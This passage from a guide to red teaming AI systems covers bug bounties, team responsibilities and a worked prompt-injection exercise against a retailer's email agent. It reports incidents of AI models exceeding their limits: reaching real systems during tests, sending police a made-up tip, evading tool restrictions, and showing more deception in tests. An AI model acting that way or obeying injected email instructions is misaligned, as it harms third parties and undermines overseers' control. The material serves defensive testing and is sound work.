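This makes bounties a poor basis for a living. To earn the $150,000 that the retailer pays an application security engineer, a tester would need 20 maximum awards a year from OpenAI's safety bounty or three from its biology bounty, and would get no paid holidays or pension. In the roughly two years to October 2025, Google paid a little over $430,000 for flaws in AI products. That is about $215,000 a year shared among everyone who found flaws, or two-thirds of the minimum salary for one product red teamer at Anthropic. A newcomer can reasonably treat bounties as occasional income and a way to build a public record, although non-disclosure agreements may rule out the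 public record.

People experienced at finding conventional security flaws have better prospects. OpenAI now offers five tiers of loyalty bonuses, which should make regular work more worthwhile but will also give more of the money to people who already do well.

### Writing the rules

If a retailer wants a bounty for its customer-service agent, the scope should name the system and the effects that qualify for a reward, such as an incoming email making the agent pay a refund, change bank details or disclose customer data. Participants should attack a copy of the system with invented customer records. A rude reply doesn't qualify for a reward, though the customer-service department may still want to know about it.

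Public programmes attract more kinds of people than private ones but are harder to manage. Anthropic (2025) kept its May programme invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. For dangerous subjects, requiring an application also lets the company check who is applying.

As proof, the retailer should ask for the same details of each attack as in its hiring test. OpenAI's safety bounty requires hijacking attacks to work at least half the time. This rule keeps out flukes and helps the people checking reports, but it is less useful for measuring risk. An attack that works once in ten tries would not qualify, yet a thief could still succeed with it by sending more emails. Retests are also unreliable near the threshold. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50% and staff try it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it will work fewer than five times. The retailer could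 accept a lower success rate and pay according to the likely loss.

A severity scale makes payments more predictable. Anthropic has drafted one for hacking-related jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
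- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The scores add up to a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the finding gets level 0 whatever its other qualities. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak result would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is an early draft for one kind of harm, so the retailer would have to replace the first question with one about money or customer data.

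The rules should set a reward for each level, a limit on total spending, a deadline for the first reply to finders, and a date after which finders may publish. They should also name who decides, explain how finders can appeal, and promise no legal action against people who follow the rules. Silence from the company damages trust. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic didn't answer emails about its mistakes and that a reported jailbreak still worked. This is one person's account, but a promised reply date would let both sides check such a claim.

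### Duplicates, AI-written reports and silence

Several people often find the same flaw, and most programmes pay only the first. AI tools make these duplicates more common. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says Anthropic shortened the deadline for flaws it reports to others because rediscovery is increasingly likely. Duplicates are also hard to define for language models. Gray Swan removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but its data still contained 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios. A company should pay once for each underlying weakness and tell later finders which earlier report covered theirs.

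AI can also write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Banning AI would exclude good testers who use it. A better filter is to require a script that staff can run to confirm the flaw. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports.

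Prizes also influence what people look for. Leaderboards that rank speed and total successes encourage participants to reuse one working attack, while a large prize for a universal jailbreak draws attention away from small, frequent failures. At the 2024 DEF CON event, $50 awards led participants to submit mass-produced jailbreaks.

If nobody reports anything, the system may be safe or people may not have tried to break it. Anthropic's first test is unusually informative because the company published the hours spent and the number of participants. But one team still found a universal jailbreak in the public challenge that followed. The first version of the system had also refused too many harmless questions, which probably made it harder to break. A company that receives no reports should at least find out how many people tested the system and what they tried, and pay someone to examine the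 parts they ignored.

### The cost of 900 submissions

Suppose a larger company runs a public bounty and receives 900 submissions. At 15 minutes each, a first reading takes 225 hours, or more than five and a half weeks of full-time work. If 40 reports are valid and earn $2,000 each, the rewards cost $80,000. If staff time costs $100 an hour, the first reading adds $22,500, for a total of $102,500, or about $2,560 per valid report.

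The actual cost is likely to be higher. If 100 submissions look plausible enough to need a two-hour retest, that adds 200 hours and $20,000. If AI-written reports also double the number of submissions without adding any valid ones, the first reading takes another 225 hours, bringing the total to $145,000. The company should also budget for a large number of valid reports, because 80 would cost $160,000 in rewards alone.

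The same $145,000 would buy about 967 hours from contractors at $150 an hour, before the cost of managing them. If they took less than 24 hours to find each valid flaw, hiring them would be cheaper. Contractors might still miss flaws that only one person in a large crowd would think to look for.

A public bounty makes little sense for the retailer yet. Its new engineer would spend over a month reading reports, many of them about flaws that should already have been found during the 40-hour contract. Once the engineer has fixed those flaws, the retailer could invite ten testers and set aside $10,000 for rewards. Until then, it should publish an address for reports and make sure somebody answers them, because customers and hackers may find flaws anyway.

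## Dividing work among security, trust-and-safety and alignment teams

Some reports sent to the retailer's new reporting address will be work for teams other than security. Suppose a customer complains that the customer-service agent gave her home address to a stranger. If the stranger planted an instruction in an email, the retailer has a security problem. If he got the address by posing as her brother, it has an abuse problem, which trust and safety normally handles. If nobody tricked the agent and it gave out the address to settle a complaint quickly, the fault lies in how the model pursues its task, which alignment specialists study.

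Her complaint would read the same in all three cases, so someone has to check the agent's records before deciding which team should handle it. The companies in Mink and colleagues' study had not settled such questions.

### How the three functions differ

| | Security | Trust and safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual adversary | An intruder, a thief or a disloyal employee | A user who breaks the rules or harms other people | Often nobody, because the model misbehaves by itself |
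| Main evidence | Logs showing that someone crossed a boundary | Conversations and account histories, judged against a written policy | Many runs of one task, and experiments that change one condition at a time |
| Typical speed | Hours to contain a problem | Hours to ban an account, weeks to change a policy | Weeks or months to find a cause and retrain |
| Usual power to stop things | Can shut down a system at once | Can suspend accounts and switch off features | Can advise against a release, or block it if the company has made alignment tests a condition |

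These are tendencies, and a company can give any of the teams more power, but the difference in speed is real. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking evaluations, saw signs that its models had reached the real internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. It published its assessment of why the models had behaved that way on 9 September. If the company had waited for that assessment before acting, the tests would have run for nearly seven more weeks.

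The teams also need different amounts of evidence. One leaked address is enough for a security engineer to cut off the agent's access to customer records. An alignment specialist would want to know how often the agent gives out addresses unasked and what triggers this.

### Where companies put these teams

Department names are a poor guide to who does what. Anthropic lists its product red team post under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", although the work is close to conventional security. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team, which studies models' hacking abilities, is part of the company's Policy organisation and works with Security and Safeguards. Its place in Policy makes some sense because its results are partly meant for policymakers. A separate Alignment team investigates why models misbehave.

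OpenAI's Safety Systems department contains at least two relevant teams, Preparedness and Agent Safety. Preparedness measures the abilities of new models and maintains the company's framework for extreme risks. One of its posts, OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026), involves defending the company's internal AI agents against insiders, well-resourced hacking groups and other AI agents. This is plainly a security job, but the person works outside the Security department and has to agree plans with it. Agent Safety turns real failures into training data, measures whether the training worked, and builds oversight for agents, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*.

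OpenAI places its biosafety red teaming specialist in Intelligence and Investigations, the team that looks for abuse, and expects the specialist to take findings to Preparedness, Safety Systems, Policy and Legal. A specialist who discovers that a model could help someone make a pathogen therefore has to persuade colleagues in another department, who maintain the rules for such risks.

None of these five postings gives the person or the team power to stop a release. Anthropic tells applicants to the Frontier Red Team that their work will inform decisions at the highest levels of the company, and OpenAI's biologist briefs leadership when needed. A posting might leave out a power that exists, so applicants should ask who can stop a release and when someone last did.

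Microsoft relies on one central AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by early 2025. Google DeepMind's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model's development team runs at important stages. The developers receive only general conclusions, so they can't train the model to pass those particular tests. Google's security organisation also has an AI red team, which works closely with the company's conventional red teams.

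Ordinary companies are much less specialised. An engineer at a Chinese firm with an app for virtually trying on clothes and make-up described her work in *Organization Matters*. Red-teaming is only one of her duties. She takes part in simulated attacks that the team divides up each day, and helps defend the product by telling colleagues where to make repairs. She also monitors data and tests the app's performance.

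### One incident, several causes

The 2026 incidents at Anthropic show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one team. During hacking evaluations, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations while looking for a hidden piece of data in what they had been told was a simulation without internet access. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that a misunderstanding with the evaluation firm Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such a misunderstanding is much less likely if one named person has to confirm the network settings before every test.

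Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the break-ins as both a failure of operational security and evidence of two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. To improve security, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human, and it moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. To investigate the alignment problems, it began rerunning the models under altered conditions to find out what they had believed. A closed network would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not have made the models less reckless in a later test where a connection was left open.

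That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. By the company's account, this effort still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where part of the work takes place in another organisation.

The first count of incidents was also too low. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth, from January, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 records had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

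A case at the UK AI Security Institute belonged more clearly to alignment, because the institute had intentionally given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute shared some of the responsibility, since it had let a model without its usual safeguards use the live internet, which it no longer does as standard practice.

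The October report covers milder behaviour that is even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in the model's own web tool

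Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. The first and third kinds look like security incidents, while in the fourth a model evades its developer's controls.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model sent the police an invented tip, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. A security team could fairly say that the model had broken no explicit rule. An alignment team would ask why it made up a witness statement, and a trust-and-safety team would treat a false police tip as abuse if a customer had sent it.

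The police complained less about the tip, which their system marked as spam, than about the two months it took to detect and report it. Whoever handles an incident therefore also needs to notify the people it affected outside the company. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects the public while the company improves its monitoring, but makes the tests less realistic.

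### Who owns what

A workable rule is to give each incident to the team that can stop the harm soonest, and to set a date for handing it over if the cause is another team's responsibility. Each incident should have one owner at a time. The table applies the rule to four cases, the first at the retailer and the others at a company that develops its own models.

| Case | Owner | Consulted | Who can halt deployment |
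|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email makes the retailer's agent leak customer data | The security engineer | Customer service, a privacy lawyer and the model's developer | The engineer, at once; the head of security decides when to restart |
| A user extracts dangerous instructions from a model | Trust and safety | An expert in the subject, and the staff who train the filters and the model | The head of trust and safety for one feature; the executive in charge of safety for the whole model |
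| An agent exceeds its permissions during a test | Security until it has contained the agent, then alignment | Whoever wrote the test, any outside evaluator, and legal staff | Anyone running the test can stop it; the safety executive can hold the release |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Security | Legal staff, the police, trust and safety, and the team that measures dangerous capabilities | The head of security for the affected systems; the safety executive for any related release |

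In the first case, the model's developer may be able to make the attack less likely to work, but the retailer can't wait for that. Its engineer can remove the agent's access to customer records within minutes.

In the second case, trust and safety is responsible for the written policy and can suspend the user's account, but it needs other teams to make a lasting fix. If the dangerous answer came through the retailer's chatbot, the retailer should switch off the feature and report the problem to the developer, which can check whether other customers' products have the same weakness.

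In the third case, it matters who wrote the test because the wording of the instructions has a large effect on the model's behavior. GPT-6 Astra, for example, almost stopped attacking outside targets in the UK institute's exercises once the rules banned internet access. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. An alignment team that never saw the original instructions might blame the model for behavior that a badly written test caused.

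Halting deployment won't recover the stolen weights in the fourth case, so it helps only if the thieves are still inside the systems that run the public service. The stolen copy would work without the developer's filters or account monitoring, so the staff who measure dangerous capabilities have to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Their estimate should also affect whether the company trains or releases a more capable model before it has repaired its defences.

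The person closest to the problem should be able to stop the system without asking permission, if a mistaken halt costs little. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 400 emails a day. If staff answered them instead, at five minutes per email and $25 an hour, a day without the agent would cost about $830. The retailer could let its engineer switch off the agent for 24 hours on suspicion alone, and the head of security would decide what happens next. A frontier developer would lose far more by withdrawing a model that millions of people use, so it will want a senior executive to decide. That executive should be reachable at night and have a deputy.

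### Pressure to let the defenders win

The right to stop a product doesn't help a tester whose boss has made it clear that nobody should use that right. Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li studied this kind of pressure in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China, including internal testers, contractors, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on risk. They identified three patterns, which they call organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

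Resistance, meaning refusing or delaying the changes that a finding calls for, was partly a result of timing. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned red-teaming just before release, when a serious flaw means expensive rework. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

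Another contractor's team got into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI. The team had also generated fake disaster reports, which at first amused managers so much that they considered using them on social media. The managers became furious when the tests exposed a basic design flaw that the defenders couldn't fix, and they ordered the attacks to stop.

Inertia is harder to notice because the red team does its job but finds little. One participant thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and fall into the defenders' traps. In another case, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed it. Skipping documented attacks is a bad idea with language models, because a fix often stops one wording of an attack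 but misses another.

Mediocracy means doing the minimum that a regulator will accept. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. The risk expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An employee of an e-commerce company said the firm did not want to be the least compliant in the industry but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

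The testers also had little authority. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would be badly placed to argue with a product director if they found a fundamental flaw the week before a launch. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

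The study can't show how common these patterns are. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals from other participants, all in one country. Only two participants were women, most were new to the work, and five were university researchers, who usually have no product launch to argue about. The researchers excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, and they interviewed almost only testers, so the managers' side is missing from these accounts. Each pattern rests on a few accounts, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on content.

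The accounts of resistance are still believable, because product directors in any country lose something when a launch slips. Companies can reduce the pressure by having red teamers report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. They can also require a manager who overrules a finding to sign a written reason, which makes it harder to influence red teamers through hints.

### Stopping a release in 2026

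Alignment findings can stop a release even without a security breach. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

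The decision does not show who had the final say, since a safety chief may announce a choice that the chief executive made. It was also easier than some future decisions will be, because OpenAI was never without a current model. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping.

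Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised the US government that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and produce a timetable for technical safety controls. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the "key areas" that the new controls must cover are not fully defined either.

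Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team. An auditor would learn more from a list of everyone who can hold a release, every request to do so in the past year, and the outcome of each. If a company has no such requests on record, either its models had no serious problems or its staff didn't think it was worth asking. The auditor could interview a few junior testers to find out which. The board committee may be the more useful promise, because a team overruled by an executive needs someone else to appeal to.

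### One central red team or testers in every product

Interviewees in China described resistance that grows when testers arrive late. This favours putting testers in product teams from the start, which Ren, Cheon and Li recommend along with research on the people who will use the product. But interviewees also described inertia that grows when testers know the developers' thinking too well, which favours keeping them apart. Separation doesn't guarantee independence, however, since both contractors who described pressure to let the defenders win worked for outside firms.

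A central team can compare products, share tools and resist one director's deadline, but it may be too small to test every change. A company with 12 AI products, each of which changes its model, tools or instructions once a month, would have 144 changes a year to test. A central team of four, working in pairs and spending two weeks on each exercise, could complete 46 exercises in 46 working weeks, enough for about a third of the changes. Putting a tester in every product would take 12 people, three times as many, and some would have little to do.

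The company would do better to divide the testing by difficulty. Engineers in each product team could run scripted attacks after every change, using tools that the central team maintains, much as Microsoft's central team shares its attack tool, PyRIT. These engineers need time in their schedules for the tests, or they will skip them before a launch. The central team would then spend its time on products that handle money or read messages from strangers, and on new designs before anyone has written much code.

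The retailer has one engineer and one agent, so it can't choose between two kinds of team, but it can choose who the engineer reports to. The engineer should report to the head of security rather than to the customer-service department, which wants the agent to answer as many emails as possible. The engineer should still attend that department's planning meetings, because a proposal to let the agent change delivery addresses is easy to reject at that stage. After a year or so, the engineer will be familiar enough with the system to start overlooking problems, so the retailer should pay a freelancer for another 40 hours.

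## Scoping, running and reporting a red-team exercise

The retailer wants to switch next month to a newly released version of the model behind its customer-service agent. For a first full assignment, its engineer has two weeks to find out whether a stranger's email could make the new agent pay out money or disclose customer data. Several published guides cover such an exercise and give largely the same order of work, from setting a purpose to retesting after repairs. Testers mostly have to make the harder decisions themselves, such as how many tries are enough and what counts as a success.

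### What Microsoft learned from more than 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from over 80 exercises covering more than 100 generative AI products. The team describes each finding by the system tested, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness they exploit and the resulting harm. At the retailer, for example, the agent can look up any customer (the weakness), so a stalker (the actor) might plant an instruction in an email (the technique) and learn where someone lives (the harm).

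Two of the team's five case studies support its advice to try simple attacks and to test the whole system. In one, a model refused dangerous requests when they were typed but was much easier to fool when the testers put the instructions in an image. In the other, a video-processing application contained an outdated software component that could let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal services. A tester who only typed prompts would have missed that flaw. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) similarly reports that exploits of Microsoft's Copilot shown at Black Hat in 2024 mostly used weak search permissions rather than attacking the model itself.

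The other three cases needed human judgement. The team built a system that used a language model and a synthetic voice to run scams, examined how a chatbot answered people in distress, and checked which gender an image generator gave bosses and secretaries when the prompt didn't specify one.

Microsoft chose these cases itself and did not report how many exercises found nothing serious or how long the repairs lasted, so the lessons are advice based on experience rather than measured results. The last lesson is that nobody finishes securing an AI system, and repeated rounds of breaking and fixing can only make attacks more expensive. In July 2026 Microsoft presented its External Red Team Alliance, which brings universities and regional experts into the work.

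### Purpose, permission and limits

An exercise is most useful when somebody will act on the result. Before testing starts, the engineer and the head of security agree in writing to delay the switch if testing finds any disclosure of customer data, or any refund that isn't owed and that the payment system fails to stop. Agreeing on this early makes it harder to explain away a bad result the day before launch.

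The head of security then signs a page naming the systems to attack, the dates, the testers, and who can stop the test. OWASP's list of things to settle also includes logging, what happens to the data afterwards, and "deconfliction", which means making sure defenders can tell the test from a real attack. The retailer should also get the model developer's written permission. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had flagged their lab's red-teaming as a breach of its terms of use and cut off the lab's access.

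The engineer attacks the copy of the agent, which contains invented customers. Before each session, one named person confirms that the copy cannot reach the live payment system or the internet. This check was missing when Claude models broke into real organisations. Testing stops if a real customer's details appear, an email leaves the test mailbox or logging fails.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend similar precautions for frontier developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI.) The agencies' term "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take.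 A refund triggered by a planted instruction isn't a control incident, so the retailer's log needs separate categories for successful attacks and for misbehaviour nobody provoked.

### Threat model, access and test plan

The engineer and the fraud analyst rank attackers by likely loss. They put strangers with an email address first and dishonest customers second, and they leave out thieves who have already hacked an employee's account. The report will mention that omission.

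OWASP divides the work into testing the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system, and its use by people and other agents. The retailer leaves most of the model testing to the model's developer and concentrates on the rest. It also gives the engineer the agent's written instructions and the payment logs, which a thief would not have, because the engineer has only two weeks and a thief has longer.

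For systems built deep into a business, OWASP suggests considering an "assumed breach" test, which starts as if the attacker has already got past the first defence. For example, an engineer sends commands straight to the payment system, as a hijacked agent would. In an hour, and without prompt injection, the engineer finds that the system refuses any refund above $200 but accepts several refunds on the same order.

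The engineer also needs attack emails. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, of whom ten reused existing collections of prompts and twelve made their own. Reuse allows comparison with earlier studies, but it also means accepting someone else's idea of harm. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with the labels. Another found that a collection with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings. Making new data also requires judgement. One team that studied stigmas kept those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

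The interviewee whose approach best fits the retailer starts by asking what the application is for. Public collections contain little about refund fraud, so the engineer writes new emails based on the analyst's cases. The plan combines three goals (an undeserved refund, a change of bank details and another customer's address) with four places in an email to put the instruction, making 12 attacks. A script sends each attack 300 times to the new version of the agent and 300 times to the current version, for 7,200 emails. The engineer also sends 200 genuine customer emails to check that the agent still does its job.

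### What 300 failures show

If an attack's true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries, so getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive failures.

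Even a 1% success rate is dangerous when emails cost almost nothing to send. Each attack's bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 12 independent attacks, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 46%. To be 95% confident about all 12, the engineer should use a bound of about 1.8% for each.

The tries also have to be independent, so the script must reset the agent every time. If the model always gave the same answer to the same email, 300 tries would reveal no more than one. Above all, the bound applies only to that email, on that version, with those settings. It doesn't cover untried attacks, and the agent may respond quite differently to a slightly reworded email.

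### Deciding what counts as a success

How practitioners define red teaming affects how they score it. Among the 22 interviewees, those who saw it as a search cared about the attack success rate and the variety of prompts covered. The two who saw it as detecting bad content compared answers with labels fixed in advance.

Both approaches run into unclear cases. Some models began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Some attacks worked once and failed on the next try. Interviewees were also unsure whether instructions for a weapon counted as harmful if they were wrong, or whether quoting song lyrics broke copyright. One researcher struggled to classify prompts about cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Only eight interviewees reported any human checking, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.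 Most were PhD students, so a company team that can consult lawyers and chemists might do better.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, which tests models for developers, recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. On 1,849 prompts about hacking misuse, the leading model with downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. They also have hacking experts judge whether what a coding agent built is dangerous.

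The retailer can similarly score whether the agent obeyed the planted instruction and, separately, whether any money or data left the company. In each row below, one of the four placements caused all the successes.

| Goal of the attack | Agent obeyed, new version | Money or data left, new version | Agent obeyed, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's address | 21 of 300 | 21 | 18 of 300 |
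| Change of bank details | 9 of 300 | 0 | 11 of 300 |
| Undeserved refund | 4 of 300 | 4 | 5 of 300 |

The other nine attacks failed every time on both versions. The differences between the versions are well within chance.

### Severity and the report

The engineer gives the address leak the highest severity because it works about 7% of the time, anyone can attempt it, and the retailer can't take back a disclosed address. The refund attack is rated high in combination with a second flaw, which is that the payment system accepts repeated refunds. The attack works 4 times in 300, which would earn a thief about $2.70 per email, but an email requesting ten refunds could earn ten times as much. The bank-details attack is rated low because the payment system requires the customer to confirm any change. It still goes in the report because that confirmation is the only protection for the money.

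The engineer calls the head of security about the address leak that afternoon, without waiting for the report, because the current version has the same flaw and is answering real customers. Until the flaw is fixed, the live agent only drafts replies for staff to approve.

The report gives each finding a page covering:

- what an attacker needs, and the exact email and settings that reproduce the result
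- the numbers of tries and successes, with the model version and the dates
- the likely loss and the severity, with reasons
- the proposed repair, its owner and a deadline

A final page lists what the engineer did not test, including attacks spread over several emails, photographs sent to the damage classifier, and emails in languages other than English. The first omission matters because, in research that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite, some models were much easier to break after several turns of conversation.

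### Repair, retest and disclosure

The lookup tool now returns only the records of the customer whose account matches the sender's verified address. This is better than telling the agent more firmly to keep addresses private, because an ordinary software test can confirm the change with a yes or no, while it would take another few hundred tries to see whether the firmer instruction had helped. The payment system now limits total refunds per order.

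The engineer then repeats the original attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded from its experiments on hijacked agents that tests need to adapt, because red teaming can find new weaknesses in a system that already resists known attacks. A colleague who hasn't seen the repair therefore writes six new emails, and the script sends each one 300 times without any address leaking.

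The agent mishandled 3 of the 200 genuine emails before the repair and 17 afterwards, mainly because some customers write from an address that isn't on their account. The retailer starts sending a confirmation link to the address on file, and the number falls to 4. The retailer can now switch to the new model, which was not the main risk.

Disclosure starts with the people who may have suffered harm. The engineer searches 90 days of live records for similar emails and finds none. If there had been any, a privacy lawyer would have had to decide how to notify the customers. The retailer also sends the working email to the model's developer, whose other clients may be vulnerable. The two companies agree on a date after which the retailer may describe the attack publicly in general terms.

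### What the guides ask for

OWASP calls its 2025 guide an introductory primer, and the guide briefly lists techniques instead of giving full methods. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is more practical, with eight phases from planning to remediation. NeuralTrust (2026) reports that each confirmed exploit should lead to a detection rule and an automatic test that runs again after later changes. NeuralTrust is a security vendor that contributed to the manual, and one of its attacks appears in the appendix.

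*ATLAS* (2020), maintained by the American research nonprofit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques. It helps testers notice types of attack they have missed. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, and monthly releases. A test plan should therefore record which release it used. In November 2026 NIST released Maia Hamin's draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks. The draft classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST intends it to inform later practice guides.

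Standards bodies have moved more slowly. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before release and calls for operators to test again before deployment. It also encourages independent testing, a service that HackerOne sells. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, publishes a step-by-step guide in which testers try individual prompts before attacking the whole system. ISO/IEC's international specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* has been a registered project since April 2025, and the German standards body DIN lists it as a work item on its page *Artificial intelligence*.

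| Document | Main use for the retailer | What it leaves to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 guide | A checklist for scope and the parts of the system to test | Detailed methods |
| OWASP, 2026 manual | A full sequence, including scoring and regression tests | How much risk to accept |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Ideas for attacks, with shared names | How to run the exercise |
| Hamin, draft NIST taxonomy | Precise terms for the report | Planning and severity |
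| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 practices | Monitoring, stop rules and incident handling | Choice of attacks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | When to test | How many tries are enough |
| Japan AISI, guide | A sequence from single prompts to the whole system | Losses specific to its business |

The retailer could plan with the OWASP manual, check its attacks against ATLAS and ignore most of the rest. It would still have to choose its own number of tries and severity scale. Another company following the same documents could choose differently, so two reports that both cite OWASP may not be comparable. American guidance on agents is also recent. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure and improve agents' security.

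### Is red teaming a show?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent industry exercises and the research literature and found no settled scope, structure or criteria for red teaming. They wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk could "verge on security theater", though they accepted that companies might use it effectively in private. They proposed a set of questions for planning and reporting an exercise.

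Some of what they asked for now exists. Companies have a method to follow. Public contests publish how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded, and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra included outside testers' complaints that they had too little time. Test results have also had visible consequences, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The main complaint, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* repeated in 2025, still applies to much ordinary practice. The work of the Chinese testers who went through keyword lists for regulators was close to theatre. Most of the guides are voluntary, and a company can follow one while choosing easy attacks, stopping early and publishing only a sentence about the result. A customer or auditor can check for this by asking for three things, all of which the retailer can produce: the number of tries, the list of things left untested, and one example of a finding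 that changed or delayed a product.

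## Using automated tools and deciding what people still do

The script in the retailer's exercise only repeated attacks that the engineer had written. An automated red-teaming tool also writes attacks, revises the ones that fail and sorts the results. In some recent tests, such tools performed far better than people, but somebody still has to decide what they should look for and check their findings.

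### How an automated attacker works

The tool needs a target, which can be a bare model or a whole application. The retailer would connect the tool to the copy of its agent that contains invented customer records. The tool also needs a source of attack inputs, which can be a fixed collection of prompts or a language model that writes new ones for a goal such as obtaining another customer's address.

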